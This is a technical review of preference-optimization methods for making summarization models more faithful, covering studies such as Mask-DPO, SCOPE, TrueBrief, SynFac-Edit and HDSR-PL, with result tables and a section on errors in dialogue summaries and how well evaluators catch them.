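Feng and colleagues also limited training to a few of the model's layers. They took articles that each had one correct and one incorrect summary, and ran both summaries through the model. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal state whether the summary was correct. The probes were accurate on the middle layers but not on the first and last ones. Before each of the five passes through the data, they repeated this test and then trained only the layers whose probes were least accurate.

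In an experiment with Vicuna-7B, training the four layers that probing ranked worst gave consistency scores of 0.81 from ChatGPT and 0.84 from GPT-4. Training four random layers gave 0.79 and 0.80, so choosing layers by probing made only a modest difference. Training the 16 worst layers gave lower scores of 0.74 and 0.77, which Feng and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The table shows the results for all eight models, with ChatGPT's score first and GPT-4's second.

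| Model | XSum before | XSum after | CNN/DailyMail before | CNN/DailyMail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| Koala-7B | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.84 |
| Tulu-7B | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
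| BLOOMZ-7B | 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.92 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.86 |

Most models improved, but LLaMA2 became less consistent on CNN/DailyMail according to both judges, and ChatGLM2 became less consistent according to ChatGPT. LLaMA2 and ChatGLM2 had already been trained on that dataset or a closely related one, so Feng and colleagues suspect overfitting. The large gains for OPT and Pythia are misleading because neither model had learned to follow instructions, and before training they often produced web addresses or continued the article instead of summarizing it.

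ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also labeled the training data, so these scores aren't independent. In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's summary 53% of the time and the original's 20%; the rest were ties. For LLaMA2, the split was only 28% to 24%. The annotators' guidelines also favored the more comprehensive summary when both were faithful, so these figures don't measure faithfulness alone.

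Feng and colleagues compared several training methods on Vicuna, LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ. Averaged over the three models and both judges, the scores were 0.73 before training, 0.75 with PPO, 0.76 with SFT, 0.80 with DPO and 0.84 with CPO and layer selection. CPO without layer selection also scored 0.80, so the full method's lead over DPO came entirely from training selected layers, which the researchers didn't try with DPO. For LLaMA2, the full method beat DPO by only 0.01 with one judge and tied with the other.

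### Correct sentences in rejected summaries

CPO ignores the faithful sentences of an unfaithful summary, while DPO makes them less likely along with the errors. This can affect most of a summary's text. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in summaries by four small models. GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens in the unfaithful CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama-3.1-8B.

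The problem follows from the DPO margin. The log-probability of a summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so its change since training began, $d(y)$, is also a sum over sentences. Suppose the rejected summary of the warehouse item is "A fire broke out at a warehouse in Leeds. Firefighters had it under control by dawn. Twelve workers were injured." If the log-probabilities of the first two sentences each fall by 4 and that of the third, which contains the error, stays the same, the margin grows by 0.8 with $\beta = 0.1$ and the loss falls, although the error is as likely as before.

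Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the misleading sentences from the margin:

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \beta\Big[\sum_{i \in C_w} d(s_i) - \sum_{j \in E_l} d(s_j)\Big].$$

Here $C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the chosen summary, $E_l$ is the set of incorrect sentences in the rejected one, and $d(s_i)$ is the change in the log-probability of sentence $s_i$. In the warehouse example, only the sentence about injuries would count against the rejected summary. The mask also stops DPO from reinforcing any errors in the chosen summary.

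Gu and colleagues tested this on factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote several answers to each of about 8,000 questions, and a trained model called ANAH-v2 marked each sentence as correct or hallucinated. For each question, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. On test questions about new topics, 49.2% of sentences were correct before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO.

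The sentence counts fit the explanation. Ordinary DPO cut the number of incorrect sentences from 476 to 206, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 461 to 447. Mask-DPO left 161 incorrect sentences and raised the number of correct ones to 548. ANAH-v2 was used both to label the training data and to evaluate these results. With FactScore, a held-out evaluator that checks individual facts, the scores were 19.4% before training, 23.4% after DPO and 25.6% after Mask-DPO. Mask-DPO's advantage over DPO was about 2 points with FactScore, compared with 9 with ANAH-v2.

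Mask-DPO reached only 59.4% when another model wrote the answers in its training pairs, which suggests that FeedSum's pairs might have worked better if Llama-3-8B had written the summaries itself. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had a reference document in its prompt when writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones. Although the chosen answers were better, the score fell to 39.4%, below where it started.

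Mask-DPO's results concern truth about the world, and Gu and colleagues didn't test it on summaries. A version for summarization could take its sentence labels from a FineSurE-style judge. Masking would make no difference for one-sentence XSum summaries when the chosen summary is faithful and the rejected one is unfaithful, because there would be nothing to mask. It should help most with longer summaries that contain one or two errors.

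### Penalizing only the wrong words

Huang and colleagues penalized only the words that GPT-4o had marked. Their training set has about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chats. They trained the model to imitate the summaries without marks, and compared three methods of penalizing the marked words in the others.

Gradient ascent flips the sign of the usual SFT loss, so training lowers $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a marked word. Unlikelihood training raises $\log(1-p)$, which has the same form as the penalty in CPO. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

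Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both make a marked word less likely, but the strength of their updates depends on the word's probability $p$ in opposite ways. A model computes a raw score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers a marked word's raw score with a strength proportional to $1-p$, while unlikelihood training lowers it with a strength proportional to $p$. If the model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.9, the strengths are 0.1 for gradient ascent and 0.9 for unlikelihood training. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore does little about confident errors and pushes hardest on words that the model has already stopped using, which can damage the model.

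All three methods improved faithfulness compared with SFT on the unmarked summaries alone. Unlikelihood training worked best and was the least sensitive to how much weight the marked words received. GPT-4o marked the words and also provided one of the three evaluation scores. The other two came from AlignScore and another automatic metric.

Feng and colleagues had found no such benefit. In their comparison, models given unlikelihood training averaged 0.73, the same as the original models. Marking individual words may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models, data and evaluators.

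## Pairs made by adding errors to summaries or correcting them

The scorers and judges in the last two sections assess finished summaries, and a wrong assessment produces a wrong label. A developer can skip the assessment by editing one summary to make the other. If a program changes "Twelve workers escaped unhurt" to "Two workers escaped unhurt", the second version is less faithful to the warehouse item. MPO also uses no scorer, but it only assumes that sampled summaries are worse than beam search summaries.

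One method adds errors to a summary presumed to be good, usually the reference, to make the rejected summary. Another corrects the summarizer's own draft to make the chosen summary. Either method can mislabel a pair, because references often contain unsupported details and a correction can miss an error or introduce a new one.

### How SCOPE writes its rejected summaries

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, had a summarizer produce its own unfaithful examples. They reasoned that hallucinations arise when a model's general knowledge interferes with what the source says, so they provoked that interference on purpose:

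1. Split the training documents and their references into two halves, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the first half.
2. For each document in the second half, write a rejected summary one token at a time. With probability $\alpha$, the next token comes from the original pretrained model, which sees only the words written so far. Otherwise it comes from the fine-tuned model, which also sees the document.
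3. Train the fine-tuned model by DPO on the second half, with the reference as the chosen summary and the mixed text as the rejected one.

In symbols, each token of the rejected summary follows

$$y_t \sim (1-a_t)\,p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) + a_t\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $a_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text so far is "A fire broke out at a warehouse in". The pretrained model isn't given the news item, so it might continue with "Chicago". The fine-tuned model then continues from there, producing a fluent sentence with the wrong city. Many of the pretrained model's tokens introduce no error because both models would produce the same token, such as "of" after "because". A summary can therefore stay on topic even when half its tokens come from the pretrained model.

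One example in the paper starts from a table entry about Daniel Henry Chamberlain, who took office as governor of South Carolina in 1874. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the text adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote, which is an extrinsic error. At 0.4, it describes him as the first woman elected governor in the United States. At 0.8, the text is about a discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer.

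### Three regimes of noise

The noise level $\alpha$ largely determines whether the training works. Duong and colleagues tracked the likelihood of the chosen and rejected texts during DPO and found three regimes, first on table descriptions and then on SAMSum chats.

With little noise, the rejected text is very close to what the fine-tuned model would write. DPO then lowers the likelihood of both the preferred and rejected texts, and the model starts to repeat itself. This looks like likelihood displacement. Wrong labels may add to the problem. At $\alpha = 0.1$, about 12% of 20-token summaries ($0.9^{20}$) contain no token from the pretrained model. Such a summary is an ordinary output of the fine-tuned model, and on a dataset like XSum it may well be more faithful than the reference labeled as preferred.

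When the rejected text contains a lot of noise, it has so little to do with the document that the model can distinguish it from the chosen summary almost immediately. The margin grows quickly, the gradient weight falls toward zero, and the trained model stays close to the SFT model.

Between these extremes, at around $\alpha = 0.5$, the likelihood of the references held steady and the likelihood of the rejected texts fell more gradually. Duong and colleagues therefore searched only between 0.4 and 0.6 and picked the value that gave the best faithfulness score on validation data. For XSum this was 0.5 with all three models they tried, and for PubMed it was 0.4.

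### What SCOPE achieved

The table compares SCOPE with SFT on the full training set, so both methods used the same number of references. The scores are AlignScores on a 0–100 scale. The PubMed task is to summarize the conclusions of medical articles.

| Model | SAMSum, SFT | SAMSum, SCOPE | XSum, SFT | XSum, SCOPE | PubMed, SFT | PubMed, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 80.7 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 65.1 | 46.9 | 58.2 |
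| LLaMA2-13B | 81.6 | 84.2 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 47.5 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 83.7 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 43.6 | 55.4 |

SCOPE raised AlignScore in all nine cases, with the smallest gains on SAMSum, where the scores were already high. AlignScore did not label any training pairs, so it is a fairer test here than in Ye and colleagues' study, where the labelers closely resembled it. Duong and colleagues did use it to help choose the noise level, but they also tuned the competing methods on it.

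GPT-4 compared the LLaMA2-7B summaries on faithfulness alone. SCOPE beat SFT by 58.1% to 33.5% on SAMSum and by 61.0% to 36.3% on XSum, and it won 74.5% of the comparisons on PubMed. The paper's table lists 2.75% losses and 22.75% ties for PubMed, but these two figures are probably swapped, because the paper's significance test fits a loss rate of 22.75%.

In the human evaluation, five annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions but no summaries. They found SCOPE's description more faithful 40.0% of the time and SFT's 15.2%, with ties in the rest. On the same dataset, GPT-4 favored SCOPE 35.0% of the time and SFT 17.7%, which is some reason to trust its judgments of the summaries.

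Part of the improvement comes from copying. Duong and colleagues noticed that SCOPE's XSum summaries tend to quote the article directly, and for LLaMA2-7B, ROUGE-L overlap with the XSum references fell from 34.9 to 27.6. The drift penalty $\beta$ controls how much the model copies. On validation data, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised ROUGE-L from 30.7 to 33.8 but lowered AlignScore from 65.4 to 57.5.

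One of the paper's winning examples also shows that a summary can score high despite including details that aren't in the article. The article is about a Danish footballer, named only as Fischer, joining Middlesbrough from Ajax. The SFT model's summary named a different Danish striker and had an AlignScore of 0.4. SCOPE's summary scored 82.7, although it gave Fischer the first name "Nicky" and mentioned an undisclosed fee, neither of which is in the article.

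Duong and colleagues also applied SCOPE to a version of LLaMA2-7B trained on general instructions instead of on XSum. Its AlignScore on XSum rose from 84.7 to 86.6. The model fine-tuned on XSum's references had scored 56.3, about 28 points below the general-purpose model before SCOPE, and SCOPE recovered about 9 of those points. Someone who wants faithful news summaries and doesn't need the BBC's style may do better with a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the references.

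### TrueBrief: swapped names and embellished sentences

Random mixing gives little control over which errors appear. In TrueBrief, Lakara and colleagues edited reference summaries in two deliberate steps. To create intrinsic errors, a standard language-processing tool finds the named entities, such as people, places and dates, and a language model replaces them with similar but false values. Llama-3.1-8B then paraphrases one or more sentences and adds details that the source doesn't contain, which creates extrinsic errors.

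The paraphrasing prompt calls for a rewording and allows "relevant details or insights" but doesn't require an error, so some paraphrases may add nothing false. The entity swap makes the overall label more likely to be correct if the original reference was faithful.

GPT-4o scores the results by breaking each summary into single statements and checking each one against the source. The faithfulness score is the share that pass. Lakara and colleagues tested this score on summaries that people had already annotated. The 651 summaries without hallucinations averaged 0.97, and the 185 with hallucinations averaged 0.81.

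They then varied the errors in the rejected summaries and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on each version. "Light" paraphrasing changes one sentence, and "heavy" paraphrasing changes between half and all of the sentences.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.73 |
| Entity swaps | 0.71 |
| Entity swaps and heavy paraphrasing | 0.71 |
| Entity swaps and light paraphrasing | 0.77 |
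| Entity swaps, light and heavy paraphrasing | 0.74 |

Neither entity swaps alone nor swaps combined with heavy paraphrasing helped. Lakara and colleagues suggest that too much rewriting teaches the model to recognize the style of the chosen summary instead of its faithfulness. No version used paraphrasing without swaps, so the table doesn't show whether the swaps contributed to the best result.

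These differences are also small compared with the variation between measurements. A fuller table in the paper gives the best score as 0.77 ± 0.04. It lists the same model at 0.74 before training and 0.75 after SFT, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 in the main results. The real gain at this size could be close to zero.

DPO's advantage over SFT disappeared in the larger models, partly because there was almost no room to improve. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 0.95 before training, and hallucination-free summaries averaged 0.97.

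### Several rejected summaries for one chosen summary

Errors are easy to add, so each reference summary can have several damaged versions. Lakara and colleagues made three per reference, with increasing amounts of paraphrasing, and tried three ways of using them. As before, $d(y)$ is the change in a summary's log-probability since training began.

Sep-DPO treats them as three separate pairs that share a chosen summary. Add-DPO averages over the rejected summaries inside the margin:

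$$m_{\text{add}} = \beta\Big[d(y_w) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} d(y_{l_i})\Big].$$

The paper's formula divides by four instead of three. If the code does the same, the loss also falls slightly when all four summaries become more likely.

PL-DPO uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. It maximizes the probability of picking the chosen summary out of all four:

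$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta d(y_w)}}{e^{\beta d(y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\beta d(y_{l_i})}}.$$

Add-DPO pushes down on all three rejected summaries equally, while PL-DPO pushes hardest on the one with the highest $d(y)$, which is the one training has suppressed least.

None of the three variants beat ordinary DPO with one rejected summary. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 0.77, Sep-DPO and Add-DPO 0.74, and PL-DPO 0.73. At 1.5 billion, DPO scored 0.86 and the two variants tested scored 0.84 and 0.85. Lakara and colleagues conclude that "less is more", but the extra rejected summaries were the heavily paraphrased ones, which had already done poorly in the ablation. Three lightly edited summaries with different errors might have worked better.

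### SynFac-Edit: edits in both directions

Errors in medical summaries can be dangerous, and privacy rules make it hard to collect corrections from doctors. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to edit discharge instructions written for patients from hospital notes. GPT either makes a reference summary worse to produce the rejected summary, or improves a smaller model's draft to produce the chosen one. In both cases, it first lists particular facts to add or omit, then makes those edits.

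They trained on these pairs with DPO and with SALT, a method designed for small edits. SALT aligns the two summaries word by word. It raises the likelihood of words they share and words found only in the chosen summary, and lowers the likelihood of words found only in the rejected one. The factuality measure rose by 1.4% with DPO and 2.0% with SALT for Llama 2 7B, and by 2.9% and 4.6% for the older GPT-2. Human evaluators preferred the best model's output for factuality 78% of the time. An earlier version of the work, *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023), made pairs only by adding errors to references and reported factuality gains over SFT of 4.7% for Llama 2 and 8% for GPT-2.

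A doctor and two medical students checked the edits for ten examples. They judged that 54% of GPT-4's error-adding instructions produced a hallucination, compared with 33% of GPT-3.5's. One hallucination is enough to make a summary worse, so the share of correct preference labels is higher than the share of successful edits. If a summary receives four edits, each with an independent 54% chance of creating an error, it has a 96% chance of containing at least one.

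The more serious problem is that Mishra and colleagues counted about 72% of GPT-4's omissions as hallucinations, compared with 35% of its additions. Leaving out an important fact makes a summary less complete, but what remains can still be faithful. Many of these pairs therefore train summarizers for completeness, which may partly explain why training on SynFac-Edit data lowered faithfulness in Song and colleagues' FeedSum experiments.

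### HDSR-PL: a detector flags errors and the model corrects them

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, worked only in the correcting direction and made the correction more targeted. Their method, published in May 2026, has two parts. The first, HDSR, revises a summary when it is needed:

1. The model writes a draft.
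2. A hallucination detector marks the parts of the draft that the source doesn't seem to support.
3. The same model revises the draft. The prompt tells it to remove or correct marked text that is wrong, keep marked text that turns out to be accurate, and add any important facts that are missing.
4. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit.

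The second part, HDSR-PL, uses the original draft as the rejected summary and the revision as the chosen one, then uses DPO to train the model to write more like the revision on its first attempt. After training, the model needs no detector or extra revision. The errors in the rejected summaries are also ones the model itself makes.

Seethakantha and colleagues tried two detectors. The first, MedCat, is an older tool that recognizes medical terms, links them to a standard vocabulary, and flags those that appear in the summary but not in the source. The second, which they call MedAlign, is a language model prompted with a detailed list of error types.

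Two clinicians, who didn't know which method had produced which summary, marked the errors in summaries by Llama-3.1-8B and resolved their disagreements. They also rated relevance from 1 to 5.

| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions | Total | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| SFT on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
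| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| DPO on MedCat revisions (HDSR-PL) | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

SFT nearly doubled the number of errors. Doctors write discharge instructions from everything they know about a patient, but the model sees only one section of the record, so the reference instructions, like XSum's reference summaries, contain details that the input doesn't support. DPO cut the total number of errors by almost half. Relevance ratings also rose, so the model is unlikely to have just left out the difficult parts.

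Oddly, however, revising with MedCat and training on MedCat revisions reduced different types of error. Revision removed seven of the eight contradictions but left slightly more unsupported statements than before. The trained model produced two-thirds fewer unsupported statements but just as many contradictions. If the training revisions resembled those on the test notes, the model didn't simply learn to make the same changes.

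An earlier experiment on the same task showed a similar pattern. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed the unsupported details by hand from 100 doctors' summaries and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the result. Twenty summaries from this model contained 27 unsupported statements and 4 contradictions, compared with 49 and 3 from a model trained on the original summaries. Both models omitted about 3.7 key facts per summary. Perhaps unsupported additions are mostly a habit that training can break, whereas contradictions come from misreading the note. This is only a guess, because both studies found so few contradictions.

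### How far to trust the counts

The test data come from Hegselmann and colleagues' benchmark, which has only 20 source notes. If each model summarized each note once, 29 errors would be about 1.5 per summary and 15 would be about 0.75.

If errors were independent, the difference of 14 would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{29+15} \approx 6.6$, putting it just over two standard errors from zero. But errors tend to cluster in a few bad summaries. In Hegselmann and colleagues' data, the variance for the model trained on the original summaries was more than twice what independent errors would produce, which makes the evidence weaker. However, both models summarized the same notes, which removes some of the random variation.

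Two smaller tests also found fewer errors with HDSR-PL, although only one clinician marked the errors. Llama-3.2-3B went from 26 errors to 13, and Gemma-3-4B from 15 to 13. Together, the results make it likely that the training helps, but the true reduction for any one model could be far from 48%. The paper also labels the reported HDSR-PL results as its best, and picking the best of several versions tends to exaggerate a gain.

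Raw error counts are an imperfect measure because a summary that includes more has more chances to be wrong. With only a prompt, GPT-5 made 36 errors, more than the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, but clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries much higher for relevance.

### Why a poor detector may have produced good pairs

MedCat is a surprising choice of detector because it had performed poorly when Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on 100 model-written summaries in which two medical experts had marked 114 errors. Only 3.4% of the text it flagged overlapped with a marked error, and it found 20.3% of the errors. GPT-4, with the best prompt, found a similar share (21.5%) but had a higher precision, 13.0%. On F1, which combines the two measures, GPT-4 scored 16.2 and MedCat 5.8.

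The two detectors found almost the same share of errors, though, and differed mainly in false alarms. These figures imply that MedCat flagged roughly seven passages per summary and GPT-4 roughly two. HDSR prompts the model to keep flagged text that is accurate, so a false alarm mostly leads the model to recheck a correct statement rather than delete it. With seven flags per summary, the model may simply check more of its draft.

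MedCat found 38.5% of the unsupported medical conditions, compared with 18.5% for GPT-4. This matters because conditions were the most common unsupported detail in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, where HDSR-PL reduced them from eight to three. The whole set had only two errors about time, and GPT-4 found one of them while MedCat found neither.

A simpler explanation is that the detector matters little. The revision prompt includes an instruction to check the whole draft against the source, whether or not anything is flagged, and revision without a detector cut contradictions from eight to two. Comparing DPO on pairs made with and without a detector would settle the matter, but Seethakantha and colleagues report no DPO results for pairs made without one. They also give no error count for DPO on MedAlign's revisions, so it isn't clear how much better MedCat's pairs were. When the detectors were used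 only to guide revision, MedAlign did slightly better than MedCat, with 22 errors against 25.

### Artificial errors and real ones

A common objection to adding errors is that a summarizer may learn to avoid mistakes it would never make. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotations partly support this. Of the 114 errors in model-written summaries, 44 fell into a catch-all category for unsupported words, and swapping names, dates or numbers doesn't create errors like these. For example, one summary called a patient's pneumonia "mild", although the note gave no severity. Another mentioned the patient's "other" diabetes drugs when the note listed only one.

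The training results partly agree. Entity swaps alone didn't improve TrueBrief's smallest model. Duong and colleagues also compared SCOPE with CLIFF, an older method that uses language-processing tools to find names in a reference and then regenerates parts of the text. On XSum, CLIFF raised LLaMA2-7B's AlignScore from 56.3 to only 57.5, while SCOPE reached 65.1. But CLIFF also uses a different loss and was designed for another kind of model, so the errors it creates may not explain its smaller gain.

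Yet SCOPE's own rejected texts are unrealistic. At the noise levels that worked best, they include statements as absurd as the claim that Chamberlain was the first woman governor. The errors were most realistic at the lowest noise levels, where almost all of the text came from the summarizer, but training failed at those levels. A rejected summary can be useful without looking like a plausible mistake, as long as the model can learn to make it less likely without also making good summaries less likely.

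Real errors are useful because they are the mistakes the model tends to make, and Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO worked much better on a model's own answers than on another model's. But real errors must be found before they can be corrected, a labeling problem that artificial errors avoid. HDSR-PL also left contradictions as common as before, even though its drafts presumably contained many of them.

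SCOPE, TrueBrief and HDSR-PL differ in the kind of error, how similar the two summaries in each pair are, and how often the labels are right, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of how realistic the errors are. A cleaner experiment would keep the summarizer and the chosen summaries fixed. One set of rejected summaries would contain real errors confirmed by people, and the other would contain the same number of artificial errors in otherwise identical text.

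## Dialogue and meeting summaries

Most of the results so far concern news, reports and clinical notes. Chats and meetings have several speakers, who interrupt and correct each other and leave things unsaid. Summarizers can therefore make mistakes more easily, and automatic labelers have more trouble catching them.

### Why conversations are hard

Suppose three friends are planning a birthday dinner in a group chat. Nina asks who can collect the cake on Friday, and Tom writes, "I'll get it." Priya asks if her brother can come, and Nina says yes. A few messages later Tom adds, "Stuck at work Friday, Priya can you?" Priya answers, "Fine, but you're paying." Nina then says they might move the dinner to Saturday if it rains.

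A faithful summary would be "Priya will collect the cake if Tom pays for it. Nina may move the dinner to Saturday if it rains." No single message states the first sentence, so the summarizer has to combine three. It also has to detect that Tom has withdrawn his offer, resolve "you" to Priya in one message and Tom in the next, and interpret "fine" as a promise.

A labeler has to do the same work to check the sentence. A scorer like SummaC-ZS, which scores each claim against the one sentence that best supports it, would probably give "Tom will collect the cake" a higher score because Tom wrote "I'll get it." If those two summaries formed a preference pair, the scorer could choose the wrong one.

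Language models make the same mistake on real chats. *Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models* (She, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a man asked to bring in the laundry replies that he isn't home and will tell Brian to do it. ChatGPT answered that the man himself would bring it in.

### Two lists of error types

*CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) sorts errors in chat summaries into eight types. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, including several that arise only when a summary retells what speakers said. The table applies both lists to bad summaries of the cake chat.

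| Summary sentence | Problem | CONFIT type | DIAL-SUMMER type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina will pay for the cake. | Wrong person | Wrong reference | Speaker misattribution |
| Nina moved the dinner to Saturday. | A possibility becomes a fact | Modality | Changed meaning |
| Priya agreed to get the cake, and then Tom said he was busy. | Wrong order | None | Wrong turn sequence |
| Tom is stuck at work on Friday. | Tom's claim becomes a fact | None | Viewpoint distortion |
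| Priya agreed because she lives near the bakery. | Invented reason | No exact match | Extrinsic context |

Whether viewpoint distortion counts as an error is a matter of judgment. Few readers would object to the sentence about Tom, but Ramnath and colleagues note that the same distortion could cause problems in a summary of a bank customer's call. Both lists also include omissions, which affect only completeness.

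CONFIT's definitions compare a summary with the human-written reference, so an error in the reference can make a correct summary look wrong. She et al. cite earlier annotations that found factual errors in 9.3% of the references for 150 SAMSum chats.

### How common the errors are

On those 150 chats, 36.7% of summaries by older BART-based models contained a factual error, compared with 16.0% for ChatGPT and 11.3% for GPT-4. Across the six language models that She and colleagues tested, the most common mistake was adding, dropping or swapping a participant.

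Ramnath and colleagues found a much higher rate. They had Llama-3.3-70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and human annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. The annotators counted even small shifts in meaning as errors. Invented material tended to come at the end of a summary, often as a closing comment. Omitted turns were mostly from the middle of the conversation.

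*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 language models on 1,800 conversations of six kinds. An LLM judge checked each fact in each summary. Everyday chats, the shortest conversations, generally had the least faithful summaries. The judge found support for 93.1% of the facts in GPT-5's chat summaries and 98.2% in its meeting summaries, although the meetings were almost 50 times as long. However, many models left out much of the important content from meetings.

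With 93.1% of facts supported, many summaries still contain an error. If a summary contains eight facts and each independently has a 93% chance of being supported, the chance of at least one error is 44%.

Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to make a model's summaries more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, covered more key facts than the related DeepSeek-V3 (71.7% against 60.1%), but a slightly smaller share of its statements was supported (95.7% against 96.2%).

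### How well scorers and judges find them

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of older labelers. Five language models each summarized 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, focusing on particular topics, and professional linguists checked every sentence. On main topics, even the best summarizer, GPT-3.5-Turbo, made an error in 22.2% of its interview summaries and 10.9% of its meeting summaries.

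The table shows how well automatic evaluators found the errors in main-topic summaries, sentence by sentence.

| Evaluator | Errors missed, interviews | False alarms, interviews | Balanced accuracy, interviews | Balanced accuracy, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 41.8% | 26.1% | 66.1 | 63.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 17.8% | 47.2% | 67.6 | 62.6 |
| AlignScore | 37.9% | 23.9% | 69.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.0% | 3.7% | 61.6 | 56.0 |
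| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 1.4% | 64.9 | 67.5 |

The entailment scorers flagged many correct sentences, while GPT-4 missed more than two-thirds of the incorrect ones. GPT-4 did much better on summaries of marginal topics, with balanced accuracies of 80.2 for interviews and 90.3 for meetings. When a conversation barely mentions a topic, summarizers tend to add outside information, which is easier to spot than a subtle misreading.

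GPT-4 may be the better choice for labeling preference pairs, despite its lower accuracy on interviews. Suppose one summary is a correct sentence and the other is a wrong one, and the labeler passes or fails each. With the error rates above, and if mistakes are independent, GPT-4 would order 31% of such pairs correctly and 1% incorrectly, and would give both sentences the same verdict in the rest. About 97% of its preference labels would be right. SummaC-Conv would order 43% correctly and 8% incorrectly, so only 84% of its labels would be right. However, a summarizer trained on GPT-4's labels would learn little about the errors GPT-4 overlooks.

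Newer evaluators do better on these conversations, and their scores aren't consistently lower on dialogue than on news. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which includes the TofuEval summaries, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 72.0 on interviews and 82.2 on meetings, compared with 69.1 on CNN/DailyMail and 76.3 on XSum. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher on both kinds of conversation than on either news dataset. But the comparison isn't like for like, because the benchmark's news summaries come from older summarizers and its conversation summaries include the easier marginal topics.

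DIAL-SUMMER is a harder test. Ramnath and colleagues gave four judges a definition of each error and a few examples, then asked them to check every sentence. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 67.2 | 68.4 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
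| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Wrong linking of details | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |

Three of the four judges were fairly good at detecting when a summary had confused the speakers, but all four were close to chance at detecting changes of meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges accept small changes that the annotators counted as errors. In that case, the low scores partly reflect different standards. Preference labels from these judges would probably do more to train a summarizer to attribute statements to the right speaker than to preserve distinctions in meaning, such as the one between "might" and "will."

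Listing the DIAL-SUMMER error types in the prompt, instead of giving a basic definition of hallucination, raised summary-level accuracy by 1 to 3 points for three judges and lowered it by 3 points for Llama. With only 192 summaries, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

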